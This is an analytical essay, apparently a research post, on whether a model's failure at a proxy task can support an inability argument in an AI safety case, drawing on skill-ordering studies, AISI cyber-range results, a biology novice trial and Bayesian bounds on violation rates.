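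The easy questions were also public before the test, while the hard ones were new. Yang and colleagues note that OpenAI had found about 25% of HumanEval, the source of the easy coding questions, in GPT-4's training data. A model that has memorized easy answers will seem more consistent than it is. For models available only through a paid interface, the researchers kept sampling after a run of failures until they got a correct answer or reached a limit. This raises the estimated success rates, because they took extra samples only when there had been no success.

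Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama3-8B on 2,500 mathematics problems, varying the share of hard ones. Consistency generally rose with that share and was highest when 80% of the problems were hard. The same two tasks can therefore be more strongly linked in one model than in another. All 19 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest.

### The order in which models learn skills

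Another way to look for prerequisites is to track when models learn each task during training. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this for 91 small tasks, using open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Of the tasks, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or translating a word into French. The other 38 were composites, which chain simple operations together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". A task "emerged" at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold, 80% in the main comparison.

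Tasks emerged in a similar order across ten models. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came early, followed by changes of case, changes of word form and then translation. But a shared order doesn't show that later tasks depend on earlier ones, because easier tasks usually come first even without such a dependence.

Comparing composites with their components is a more direct test. Liu and colleagues predicted that no composite would emerge before its components. This held in 54 of 76 cases and failed in 22 (29%). The composite emerged before one component in 19 of those 22 cases and before both in the other three.

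The main text doesn't define the 76 cases. They can't be pairs of one composite and one component, because each case records whether the composite came before one component or both. They also can't be every composite in every model, because that would give several hundred cases. There are exactly twice as many cases as composites (38), but that may be a coincidence. Without knowing which models the cases come from, we can't convert the 29% into a violation rate across models.

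The count favours the predicted order in two ways. First, Liu and colleagues sampled about 20 checkpoints per model and counted a case as correct if a composite and its component emerged at the same checkpoint. Second, composites that never emerged couldn't break the order. Twelve of the 38 composites involve spelling a word backwards, and models usually scored zero on such tasks throughout training. These cases are as uninformative as models that never pass the threat task. If every composite appears twice among the 76 cases, 24 cases involve backward spelling, and the 22 inversions would all come from the other 52, a rate of 42%.

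Some inversions may come from how the components were tested. All three composites that emerged before both components involve finding a first letter. In the example given for the first-letter component, the model sees a six-word sentence, while the composites start from a single word or name, so the component test may require something the composites don't. A composite can also be easier than one of its components. To pass the translation task, a model has to produce the whole French word, but a composite may require only the word's first letter, which the model might guess.

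An inversion during training may also disappear by the end. If the model learns the component task one checkpoint later, the finished model passes both tasks and shows no violation.

The agreement between models depends heavily on using a fixed threshold. Liu and colleagues also tried a relative threshold, under which a task counts as emerged once the model reaches a set fraction of its own best score on that task. This table compares the results for nine models.

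| Definition of emergence | Average correlation between models | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 50% of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 |

A fixed threshold can create an order of emergence. Suppose a model's accuracy on two tasks rises in a straight line over 1,000 billion tokens of training, from zero to 100% on one and from zero to 60% on the other. At a threshold of 50% accuracy, the first task emerges after 500 billion tokens and the second after 833 billion. At a threshold of half the best score on each task, both emerge after 500 billion. The fixed threshold separates the tasks only because the model ends up better at one of them. If mostly the same tasks are hard for different models, the models' emergence orders will correlate even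 when no task depends on another.

Liu and colleagues prefer the fixed threshold because a model whose best score is low can reach half of that score without being able to do the task. The same reason applies to evaluators, whose mastery rules are also fixed thresholds. But they should check whether the order changes at another threshold before treating the order as a property of the tasks.

Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on each composite task would develop, using tasks with similar internal representations in the model. In every model, the average prediction error was larger when they used only simple tasks than when they also used other composites. Accuracy on the components evidently didn't determine when a model would learn to combine them. The components could still be precursors, because a precursor can be necessary without being sufficient.

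### School mathematics in models and students

Cui and colleagues tested more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the New York curriculum. For every question a model answered correctly, they calculated the share of the question's prerequisites that the model also answered correctly. They did the same for 18,066 students who had worked on the questions. The table shows the results for the students and five of the eight models.

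| | Accuracy on all questions | Prerequisites passed, for solved questions | Solved questions with every prerequisite passed | Estimated success after failing a prerequisite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21.7% | 29.9% | 8.2% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.6% | 79.0% | 20.8% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 84.9% | 31.1% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.0% | 86.2% | 28.0% | 78% |
| Qwen3-80B | 92.5% | 93.9% | 48.2% | 75% |
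| Students | 79.6% | 93.6% | 72.7% | 25% |

The last column is a rough estimate from the first two, assuming that prerequisites and the questions that depend on them are of average difficulty. By this estimate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solves a question 79% of the time after failing one of its prerequisites, compared with 84% overall, so failing a prerequisite barely predicts failing the later question. This small difference may itself be an artefact, because prerequisites are probably easier than the average question. A model would then pass more than 84% of them even if they were unrelated to the questions it had solved.

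Mislabelled questions don't explain this result. If about 63% of the links between questions are right, as estimated earlier, and those links are strict prerequisites, Claude Sonnet 4.6 should pass all the prerequisites in the correct links and about 84% of those in the rest. That comes to 94% overall, above the 84.9% it achieved. When Cui and colleagues repeated the analysis on the questions whose labels they had confirmed by hand, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still passed only 86.3% of the prerequisites.

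Chance errors and faulty questions are more plausible explanations. One question asks for the width of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 metres and a length of 7 metres. It is surprising that a model released in 2026 would fail 16% of a test at this level, or do no better than Qwen2.5-32B, a much older open model. Some of its failures may come from the translation, the answer format or the grading. Such failures would affect both prerequisites and later questions, and would hide a real dependence between the skills. Cui and colleagues report only one run per model, so we can't tell how many of the failures would recur.

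The students and the models did different tests, which may explain why the students seem to follow the prerequisites and the models don't. The models answered every question in English translation, while the students' results come from logs of their work on the original questions. Those logs create several problems.

Cui and colleagues don't explain how they treated prerequisites that a student never attempted. They probably left them out, since counting them as failures would have made the students' 93.6% pass rate on individual prerequisites very hard to reach. Leaving them out would most affect the share of solved questions for which a student passed every prerequisite. A question has 16.4 prerequisites on average. If a student attempted only five of them and had a 93.6% chance of passing each, they would pass all five 72% of the time, which is almost exactly the students' figure. Qwen3-80B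 had nearly the same pass rate on individual prerequisites, but it had to attempt them all.

Differences in ability between students can make unrelated questions look related, as in Linacre's simulated data, but the effect here is small. Cui and colleagues report average accuracies of 64%, 80% and 89% for three groups that each contain 30% of the students, which implies about 97% for the top tenth. If all students attempted the same number of questions, these differences would raise the share of prerequisites passed only from 79.6% to about 81%.

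The students' results may partly reflect how they were taught, a problem Phillips and Kane pointed out. Students may have practised the prerequisites shortly before the later questions, and teachers may not have given the later questions to struggling students.

A rough calculation suggests that something besides the prerequisites raises the students' figure. On the questions with confirmed labels, students passed 95.0% of the prerequisites. If 63% of all the links are right and students pass 95.0% of those, they must pass about 91% of the wrong ones to reach 93.6% overall, which is far above their average accuracy of 79.6%. This may be partly because a wrong label often names a related skill, as in several examples that Cui and colleagues print.

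The confirmed labels cover only 317 questions, too few to settle the comparison. These questions have fewer prerequisites, 7.7 on average, so Cui and colleagues expected learners to pass all the prerequisites more often. The share of cases in which they did rose from 72.7% to 81.6% for students and from 48.2% to 55.7% for Qwen3-80B, but it fell for six of the eight models.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether seeing solved prerequisite problems helps models. They put three solved problems in the prompt before each question and compared different ways of choosing them. Problems that shared a skill with the question or had similar text helped the most. Prerequisite problems raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.5 for Qwen3-80B, and lowered it slightly for Qwen2.5-7B. Cui and colleagues conclude that models match patterns and do not build on prerequisites. But solved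 prerequisite problems can help only models that lack the prerequisite, and most of these models already passed most prerequisites.

### Ordered averages and individual models

Cui and colleagues then asked whether a stronger model solves every question that a weaker one does. For each pair of models, they took the share of the weaker model's solved questions that the stronger model also solved, and rescaled it so that 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete overlap. This is Loevinger's H calculated for two models instead of two tasks, so a violation is a question that the weaker model solves and the stronger one fails.

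Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini had almost equal accuracies, 84.0% and 85.0%, but an overlap of only 0.38. That overlap implies that each solved more than 300 questions that the other failed. They disagreed on about one question in six. The open models overlapped more with one another, which Cui and colleagues attribute to shared training data.

The knowledge states of student groups overlapped almost completely, but comparing them with the models is unfair too. Cui and colleagues divided the students into low, medium and high groups, and counted a question as part of a group's knowledge state if more than half of the group's answers to it were correct. They based each model's knowledge state on that model's answers alone.

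Averaging can make results look nested when those of the individuals are not. Suppose two groups have the following pass rates on three questions:

| | Question A | Question B | Question C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker group | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Stronger group | 95% | 85% | 70% |

With a cutoff of 50%, the weaker group's knowledge state is {A, B} and the stronger group's is {A, B, C}, so the states are nested. The questions also have the same order of difficulty in both groups. But if each student's results on the three questions are independent, 15% of the stronger students who pass C fail B, which is 10.5% of that group (0.70 × 0.15). Neither the group states nor the average pass rates show this. Evaluators who sorted models into three large groups and averaged their results would probably find neat nesting too.

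The same distinction applies to work on shortening benchmarks. *ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a full benchmark, grouped the questions they answered in similar ways, and kept one question from each group. It produced short versions of more than 100 benchmarks. On models that had not been used to choose the questions, the short versions reproduced full scores with an average error of 0.2 to 2 percentage points, and their model rankings had an average correlation of about 0.98 with the full benchmarks' rankings.

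Despite this regularity, models with similar accuracy can differ in which questions they answer correctly, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini do on the school mathematics questions. These two models are a counterexample to an assumption close to a Guttman scale, which Huang and colleagues make when explaining one of their proofs. They write that models with the same accuracy tend to give nearly identical responses on questions ordered by difficulty, but this is an intuition behind a mathematical argument.

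Short benchmarks can work even if tasks don't form a prerequisite hierarchy, because a total score doesn't depend on which questions a model fails. If one model fails ten questions and another fails ten different questions of the same kinds, their scores are equal, and a well-chosen sample can predict both. The method also describes each question with five numbers, more than a single scale of difficulty would need. Its accuracy is good evidence that total scores are predictable, but little evidence about whether a model that passes one task will pass another.

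A lack of nesting between models doesn't refute a prerequisite hierarchy either, because only a chain requires every pair of models to be nested. For example, the six-state hypothesis about the simulated break-in allows one model that can exploit software flaws but not use leaked passwords, and another that can do the reverse. The low overlap that Cui and colleagues found is evidence against a single chain of skills in school mathematics, but checking the prerequisite links requires the separate test on solved questions.

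### Single questions and whole skills

The training study found more order than the study of school mathematics, which may be partly because it scored models on sets of items rather than single questions. Most of the components and composites that Liu and colleagues used contain well over 100 items, so a few slips hardly affect whether a model reaches 80%. Cui and colleagues treated each question as a separate task, so one slip or faulty answer key could break the order. They acknowledge that success on a single question is an imperfect measure of mastery, and suggest estimating mastery of whole concepts in future work. Grouping their questions by concept and setting a pass mark for each group might remove some of the disorder.

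Alternatively, much of the disorder may be real. Liu and colleagues studied small models on tasks built from known parts, which leave few ways to solve a task without a given part. Cui and colleagues tested mostly stronger models, using a curriculum written for children. Stronger models may have more ways to solve a problem without the steps a teacher would expect. Repeating each question many times, with varied wording, would show which explanation is right.

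In both ConsisEval and the school mathematics data, strong models often solved a harder question after failing an easier one. Failing a proxy task that consists of a single question, attempted once, is therefore poor evidence that a model can't do the harder task. A proxy with many questions and a fixed pass mark should be more reliable, but these studies don't show how much more.

These studies also include too few models to support a strong claim about any one pair of tasks. Even if all eight models in the school mathematics study had passed a harder task and its supposed precursor, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be 31%. For the 19 models in ConsisEval, it would be 15%. These bounds are for independent models, but each study includes several from the same family.

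The tasks are also very different from those in a safety case. None of the four studies tested a claimed precursor of a cyberattack or of work with dangerous biological material, and each coding question in ConsisEval requires only one short function. But larger response matrices already exist for longer computer tasks. Huang and colleagues checked their short benchmarks using results from 181 systems on SWE-bench Verified, 67 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work), 53 on Toolathlon (use of software tools) and 44 on OSWorld (use of a desktop computer). Evaluators could specify an order for some of these tasks and count the violations without running any new models. They would first have to check how many of the systems share an underlying model, and remove the faulty tasks that audits have found in SWE-bench Verified.

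## Testing the order when few or no models have completed the threat task

Only models that have completed the threat task can test a prerequisite claim. If none has, the results fit every claim, true or false.

The first model to complete the threat task is also the first informative model, but its developer can no longer make the inability argument about it. A safety case therefore needs evidence from other models, usually stronger ones. This favours developers who are behind the leaders. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed closed models by four to seven months. Their developers could study closed models that have already completed the threat task, but would have only a few months before their own models might complete it too.

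Many threat tasks are also illegal or too dangerous to run. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that researchers have to rely on safe proxy tasks. This again raises the question of whether failing the proxy is informative. Even when a government body can run something close to the real task, outsiders may not be able to check it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

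### Completions of the cyber ranges

AISI's cyber ranges provide the closest thing to public data on a full threat task. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system, and the attack on it has seven steps. AISI later built "Zero Energy", a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in.

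Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026. GPT-5.5 followed at the end of the month, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI published higher figures for both models, using a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The "Zero Energy" results date from December and appear in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

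| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| April | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
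| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

For "The Last Ones", the table contains only two informative models, counting the two checkpoints of one model once. If both models had passed a claimed precursor, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be 78%. "Zero Energy" also has two informative models, but they are successive models from the same company. If they count as one independent model, the bound would rise to 95%.

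The "Zero Energy" results have other limits. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and that nobody was defending the network. A setup error also started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, so the results don't show whether the models could have broken in from outside and can't be used to test claims about the skills needed to do so.

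### Skill scores compared with range completions

AISI also tests separate skills, using about 95 short exercises at four levels of difficulty. At the expert level, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. Yet GPT-5.5 initially completed the range in two of ten runs, and Mythos Preview in three. If this reversal were real, GPT-5.5 would be better at the separate skills but worse at combining them.

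The reversal is probably noise. If two equally good models complete five of 20 runs between them, a split of two and three is the most likely result. Evaluators would need about 290 runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true completion rates of 20% and 30%. A full-length run with Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85, so at that price they would spend about $25,000 per model.

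The gap in skill scores is just as small. GPT-5.5's 71.4% and Mythos Preview's 68.6% would correspond to 75 and 72 successes in 105 attempts, if each model made five attempts at each of 21 expert exercises. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the gap as within the margin of error. Earlier figures put the models in the opposite order. AISI gave Mythos Preview 73% in April, while OpenAI's system card gives GPT-5.5 66.7%, plus or minus 15.9 points. Each model's score changed by more than four points between reports, which is more than the 2.8-point gap between the models.

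The newer checkpoint had six completions and GPT-5.5 had three. This gap looks more like a real difference, but two equally good models with nine completions between them would differ by at least three 37% of the time.

An average score doesn't show which exercises each model failed, so even a real reversal would not be a violation. One result in the system card is closer to a violation. GPT-5.5 solved 19 of the 21 expert exercises (90.5%) at least once in five attempts. It failed the other two every time, but still completed the range in one of the ten runs that the card reports. Anyone who had claimed that those two exercises were precursors of the range would have to explain two violations. They could reply that five attempts are too few to show that a model lacks a skill, and that AISI allowed twice as many tokens on the range as on the exercises.

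*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, reports a similar pattern. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of the company's ten long attack scenarios at least once, but did not solve two of the 22 single-skill challenges. Again, nobody had claimed that the scenarios required those two challenges. A list of precursors written in advance would have made both sets of results much more informative.

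### Steps that models can only reach in order

AISI reports partial progress on "The Last Ones" as the number of its 32 steps completed. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Evaluators might be tempted to treat the steps as a hierarchy. Every model that completed step 20 also completed step 19, so the data form a perfect Guttman scale with an H of 1.

But no other result was possible, because a model can attempt each step only after completing the one before it. If a quiz ended at the first wrong answer, every contestant who answered question ten correctly would also have answered question nine correctly, whatever the questions were about. The absence of violations is therefore not evidence that the later skills depend on the earlier ones.

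When a task is a sequence of steps, a model that gets stuck on an early step is never tested on the later ones. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed the "Cooling Tower" range because it got stuck in the office network, before it reached the industrial controls. AISI therefore warned that the result did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. GPT-5.5 got stuck in the same part of the range.

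We also can't tell from a stall which skill a model lacks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, matched Opus 4.6 on the short exercises at all four levels of difficulty. On "The Last Ones", it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, but then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI says that such a result can't show whether the model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. If the model couldn't sustain a long plan, a proxy made of short exercises would not measure the skill it lacked.

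When models attempt each scenario separately, their results can violate the order. OpenAI's system card gives results for three models on 15 simulated attack scenarios, with 16 attempts at each. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once.

| Scenarios | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
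| 1 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

This is also a perfect Guttman scale, and this time a violation was possible, but it is still very weak evidence. Only GPT-5.5 passed the two scenarios in the third row, so it is the only model that can test whether they require the scenario in the second row. Two of the three models passed the second-row scenario, so there was a 67% chance of seeing no violation even if the scenarios were unrelated. One pair among the 11 easiest scenarios does have a clear structure, because the harder scenario adds a task to the simpler one. But all three models passed both, so the results don't show whether a model that fails the simpler one would also fail the harder one.

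### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

In biology, the public study closest to a full threat task tested people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

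Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome. The difference was not statistically significant. People with language models got further on average, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a pooled analysis, the models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

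These results can't fill in a response matrix for AI models, because each one belongs to a person using several models. The 77 people shared the same few models and could switch between them, so they don't count as 77 separate models. Results also depend on each person's skill and the questions they ask, so someone may succeed despite bad advice or fail despite good advice. In one task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials, while other tasks required manual skill that no chatbot could supply.

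The trial can't test a skill order among the participants either. Everyone had to pass a basic test of handling liquids before continuing, so nobody could complete the later tasks without passing it. Completing the central sequence also required, by definition, passing each of its three tasks.

In the trial, strong written performance by the language models was not enough to significantly increase the number of people who completed the physical work. The models had done well on biology benchmarks, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts using such models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. An inability argument depends on whether written performance is necessary, and disproving that would take a model that fails the written task but still helps people complete the physical one.

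Evaluators could look for such a model by giving each group of participants a different model. But detecting even a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate with 80% power would take about 250 people per group. Testing ten models would take more than 2,500 participants, and the models would probably be out of date before the trial ended.

### Starting models at later steps

If a model stalls early in an attack, evaluators can restart it at a later step and supply whatever the earlier steps would have produced. AISI plans to do this with the next version of "Zero Energy", which will have one starting position outside the network and one inside.

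Starting a model at a later step of the task can reveal skills that would stay hidden if it got stuck earlier. This matters because an attacker could do the early steps and leave the rest to the model.

Starting models partway through the task can also help evaluators decide which ones to give more full runs. Suppose a model completes the first half of an attack 30% of the time, and completes the second half 20% of the time when started there. If the halves are independent, it should complete the whole attack about 6% of the time. There is a 54% chance that ten full runs would all fail, and evaluators who ran only those ten could then record the model as unable to do the task. With 50 runs, the chance that every run fails drops to 5%.

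The multiplication only suggests which models may be informative, and a full run is needed to confirm it. A model that starts halfway has not had to keep track of hours of earlier work, so its success rate may be too high. It may also lack useful information that it would have picked up on the way, which could make the rate too low.

### Harmless tasks and human data

Evaluators can also test pairs of harmless tasks with the same structure as the precursor and the threat task. They could choose tasks from ordinary software or laboratory work that dozens of models can complete, which would give them far more informative models.

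Vaccaro and colleagues propose a standard for such proxies. They would rate tasks on several dimensions, calculate how similar any two tasks are, and first require a proxy to predict performance on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25 on new data. This threshold may be high enough for a forecast, but it is too low for an inability argument. An R² of 0.25 means a correlation of 0.5, which allows a violation rate of 25% if half of all models pass each task.

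A more useful result would be the violation rate for each harmless pair. Suppose evaluators test 20 pairs and find a rate of about 2% for 17 and 30% for the other three. The expected rate for another pair of the same kind is then about 6%, mostly because of the 15% chance that it resembles the three high-rate pairs. Unlike the other estimates, this one can be made before any model has completed the threat task.

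This approach assumes that the dangerous pair of tasks behaves like the harmless pairs. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that findings from benign tasks don't readily carry over to malicious ones. Developers may also remove dangerous biology from a model's training data, which could leave the model with gaps it doesn't have in ordinary laboratory work.

AISI may already have suitable data on a task between the two extremes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes simplified tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers, on which success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. It also has a separate group of tasks it calls "precursors", meaning skills upstream of hazardous capabilities. AISI could count how many of the models that pass the simplified tests fail one of these precursors. To the extent that the simplified tests resemble real self-replication, this would show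 whether "precursor" is an accurate label.

Human data are more useful for refuting a precursor claim than for supporting it. If a person completes the threat task without the supposed precursor skill, the task doesn't require that skill, and a model may not need it either. But even if every human expert has the skill, models may be able to complete the task without it.

### Predictions registered before each new model

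When informative models are rare, evaluators should be ready to use each one as soon as it appears. Before testing a new model, they can register a prediction such as "if this model completes the range at least once in ten runs, it will also pass tasks a and b at least once in ten attempts". Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes store research plans in access-controlled repositories and have independent experts review them before data collection starts.

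Testing a registered prediction can refute a precursor claim quickly, but supporting the claim takes many models. Suppose 80% of strong models pass the precursor whether or not they can do the threat task. An informative model would then have an 80% chance of passing the precursor if the tasks were unrelated, and a 100% chance under the strict claim, so each pass favors the strict claim by a factor of only 1.25. It would take 14 independent informative models to bring the chance of seeing no violations between unrelated tasks below 5%.

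A recent forecast about a cyber test shows why evaluators should write their forecasts down. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the cyber range "Zero Energy". The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range had taken five months to build and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

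Irregular's predictions about difficulty had mixed results. It sorted 226 challenges on real software and hardware into four groups by expected difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard and none of the elite. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 14%, 15%, 17% and none. Without the size of each group, we can't tell whether the hard challenges were easier than the medium ones for these models. The easy challenges were much easier than the medium and hard ones for GPT-6 Astra, but no easier for GPT-5.6 Sol.

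Separate skill scores would not have predicted how much better GPT-6 Astra was than GPT-5.6 Sol at whole attacks. On Irregular's long scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59% and Sol's was 27%. On single skills, the success rate rose from 94% with Sol to 100% with Astra for simulated network attacks, from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 51% to 52% for evading detection. Vaccaro and colleagues want to use benchmark scores to estimate how much a new model helps people cause harm, and to repeat expensive human trials mainly when the estimate is worrying. That would work badly with benchmarks on which older models already score close to 100%.

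### What scarcity does to a safety case

A developer can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much a failed proxy should lower the probability that its model can do the threat task:

P(can do the threat task | fails the precursor) = v × prior / P(fails the precursor),

where v is the violation rate. Suppose the developer's prior is 10% and 60% of comparable models fail the precursor. If v is 5%, the probability falls to 0.05 × 0.10 / 0.60, or 0.8%. If v could be as high as 39%, the upper bound from six informative models without a violation, the probability could still be 6.6%.

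| Informative models, no violations | Upper bound on v | Probability after failing the precursor, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 13% |
| 6 | 39% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 26% | 4.3% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.6% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.8% |

With two informative models, the figure is higher than the 10% prior. Two models are too few to rule out that capable models fail the precursor more often than other models do, in which case failing it would be a bad sign. That seems unlikely, but a developer who dismisses the possibility is relying on judgement about the tasks.

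Using the upper bound is cautious. A developer who wants a single best estimate can use the expected violation rate instead, but that rate depends on the prior for v. After six models without a violation, a uniform prior gives an expected rate of 12.5% and a final probability of 2.1%, while the Jeffreys prior gives 7.1% and 1.2%.

Adding a second proxy helps only modestly. Suppose the model fails two precursors, each with a violation rate of 39%, and that the two failures are independent both among models that can do the threat task and among those that can't. The probability that the model can do the threat task then falls from 6.6% to 4.2%. Failures on similar tasks usually occur together, so the real improvement would be smaller.

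The 10% and the 60% also have to hold for models like the developer's. Adding old, weak models to the panel would raise the 60% and lower the final probability, just as it inflates H.

This route alone would bring the probability below 0.1% only if v were below 0.6%. Showing that would take about 500 independent informative models without a violation. A developer with only a few informative models therefore needs other evidence, such as results from direct attempts at a simulated threat task, or evidence that safeguards would work even if the model could do the task.

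### What to report and when to retest

A report on a prerequisite claim should let readers repeat the calculation with different assumptions. It should include:

- the expected order, with its date and any later changes
- the number of informative models, and how many companies and model families they come from
- each model's successes and attempts on both tasks, with the mastery rule and token budgets
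- every violation, before and after the evaluators checked for faults
- the upper bound on the violation rate, and any prior that the final probability depends on
- differences between the simulated and real threat tasks, including setup errors, missing defences and the starting position

If task details are dangerous, evaluators can replace the tasks' names with letters and still publish the counts. An independent reviewer with access to the tasks can confirm that the labels and grading are right.

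For "Zero Energy", the central sentence might read: "Two successive models from one company completed the range, both passed the precursor, and the upper bound on the violation rate is 78%, or 95% if they count as one model." This is an illustration, since AISI has not reported a precursor test for the range. Such a sentence would show readers that the result could give the safety case little support.

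Evaluators need to retest the hierarchy whenever another model completes the threat task or someone repairs the precursor. The developer needs to retest its model after training it further or giving it better tools or a larger token budget. A new product name is not a reliable trigger for retesting, because Mythos Preview kept its name between the checkpoint that failed "Cooling Tower" and the one that completed it.

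A failed proxy is also less reassuring as models in general improve. In the example, with a violation rate of 39%, failing the precursor lowers the probability that a model can do the threat task from 10% to 6.6%. Suppose progress elsewhere raises the prior for the developer's next model to 50%, and models that can't do the threat task fail the precursor as often as before. The same failure then lowers the probability only to 39%. Even if the violation rate were 5%, the probability after a failure would be 7%, still slightly above the 6.6% in the original example.

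In April 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 cited the model's failure to produce a complete working exploit against real targets as evidence that it was below the company's "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. By August, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. A safety case should therefore expire within months, even if the model hasn't changed.

Developers of open-weight models have to do the most demanding test before release. If they release a model because it failed a proxy task, and it later turns out to be able to complete the threat task, they can correct the hierarchy but can't withdraw the copies other people have downloaded. They should test the model with the fine-tuning, tools and compute that outsiders are likely to have over the following years.
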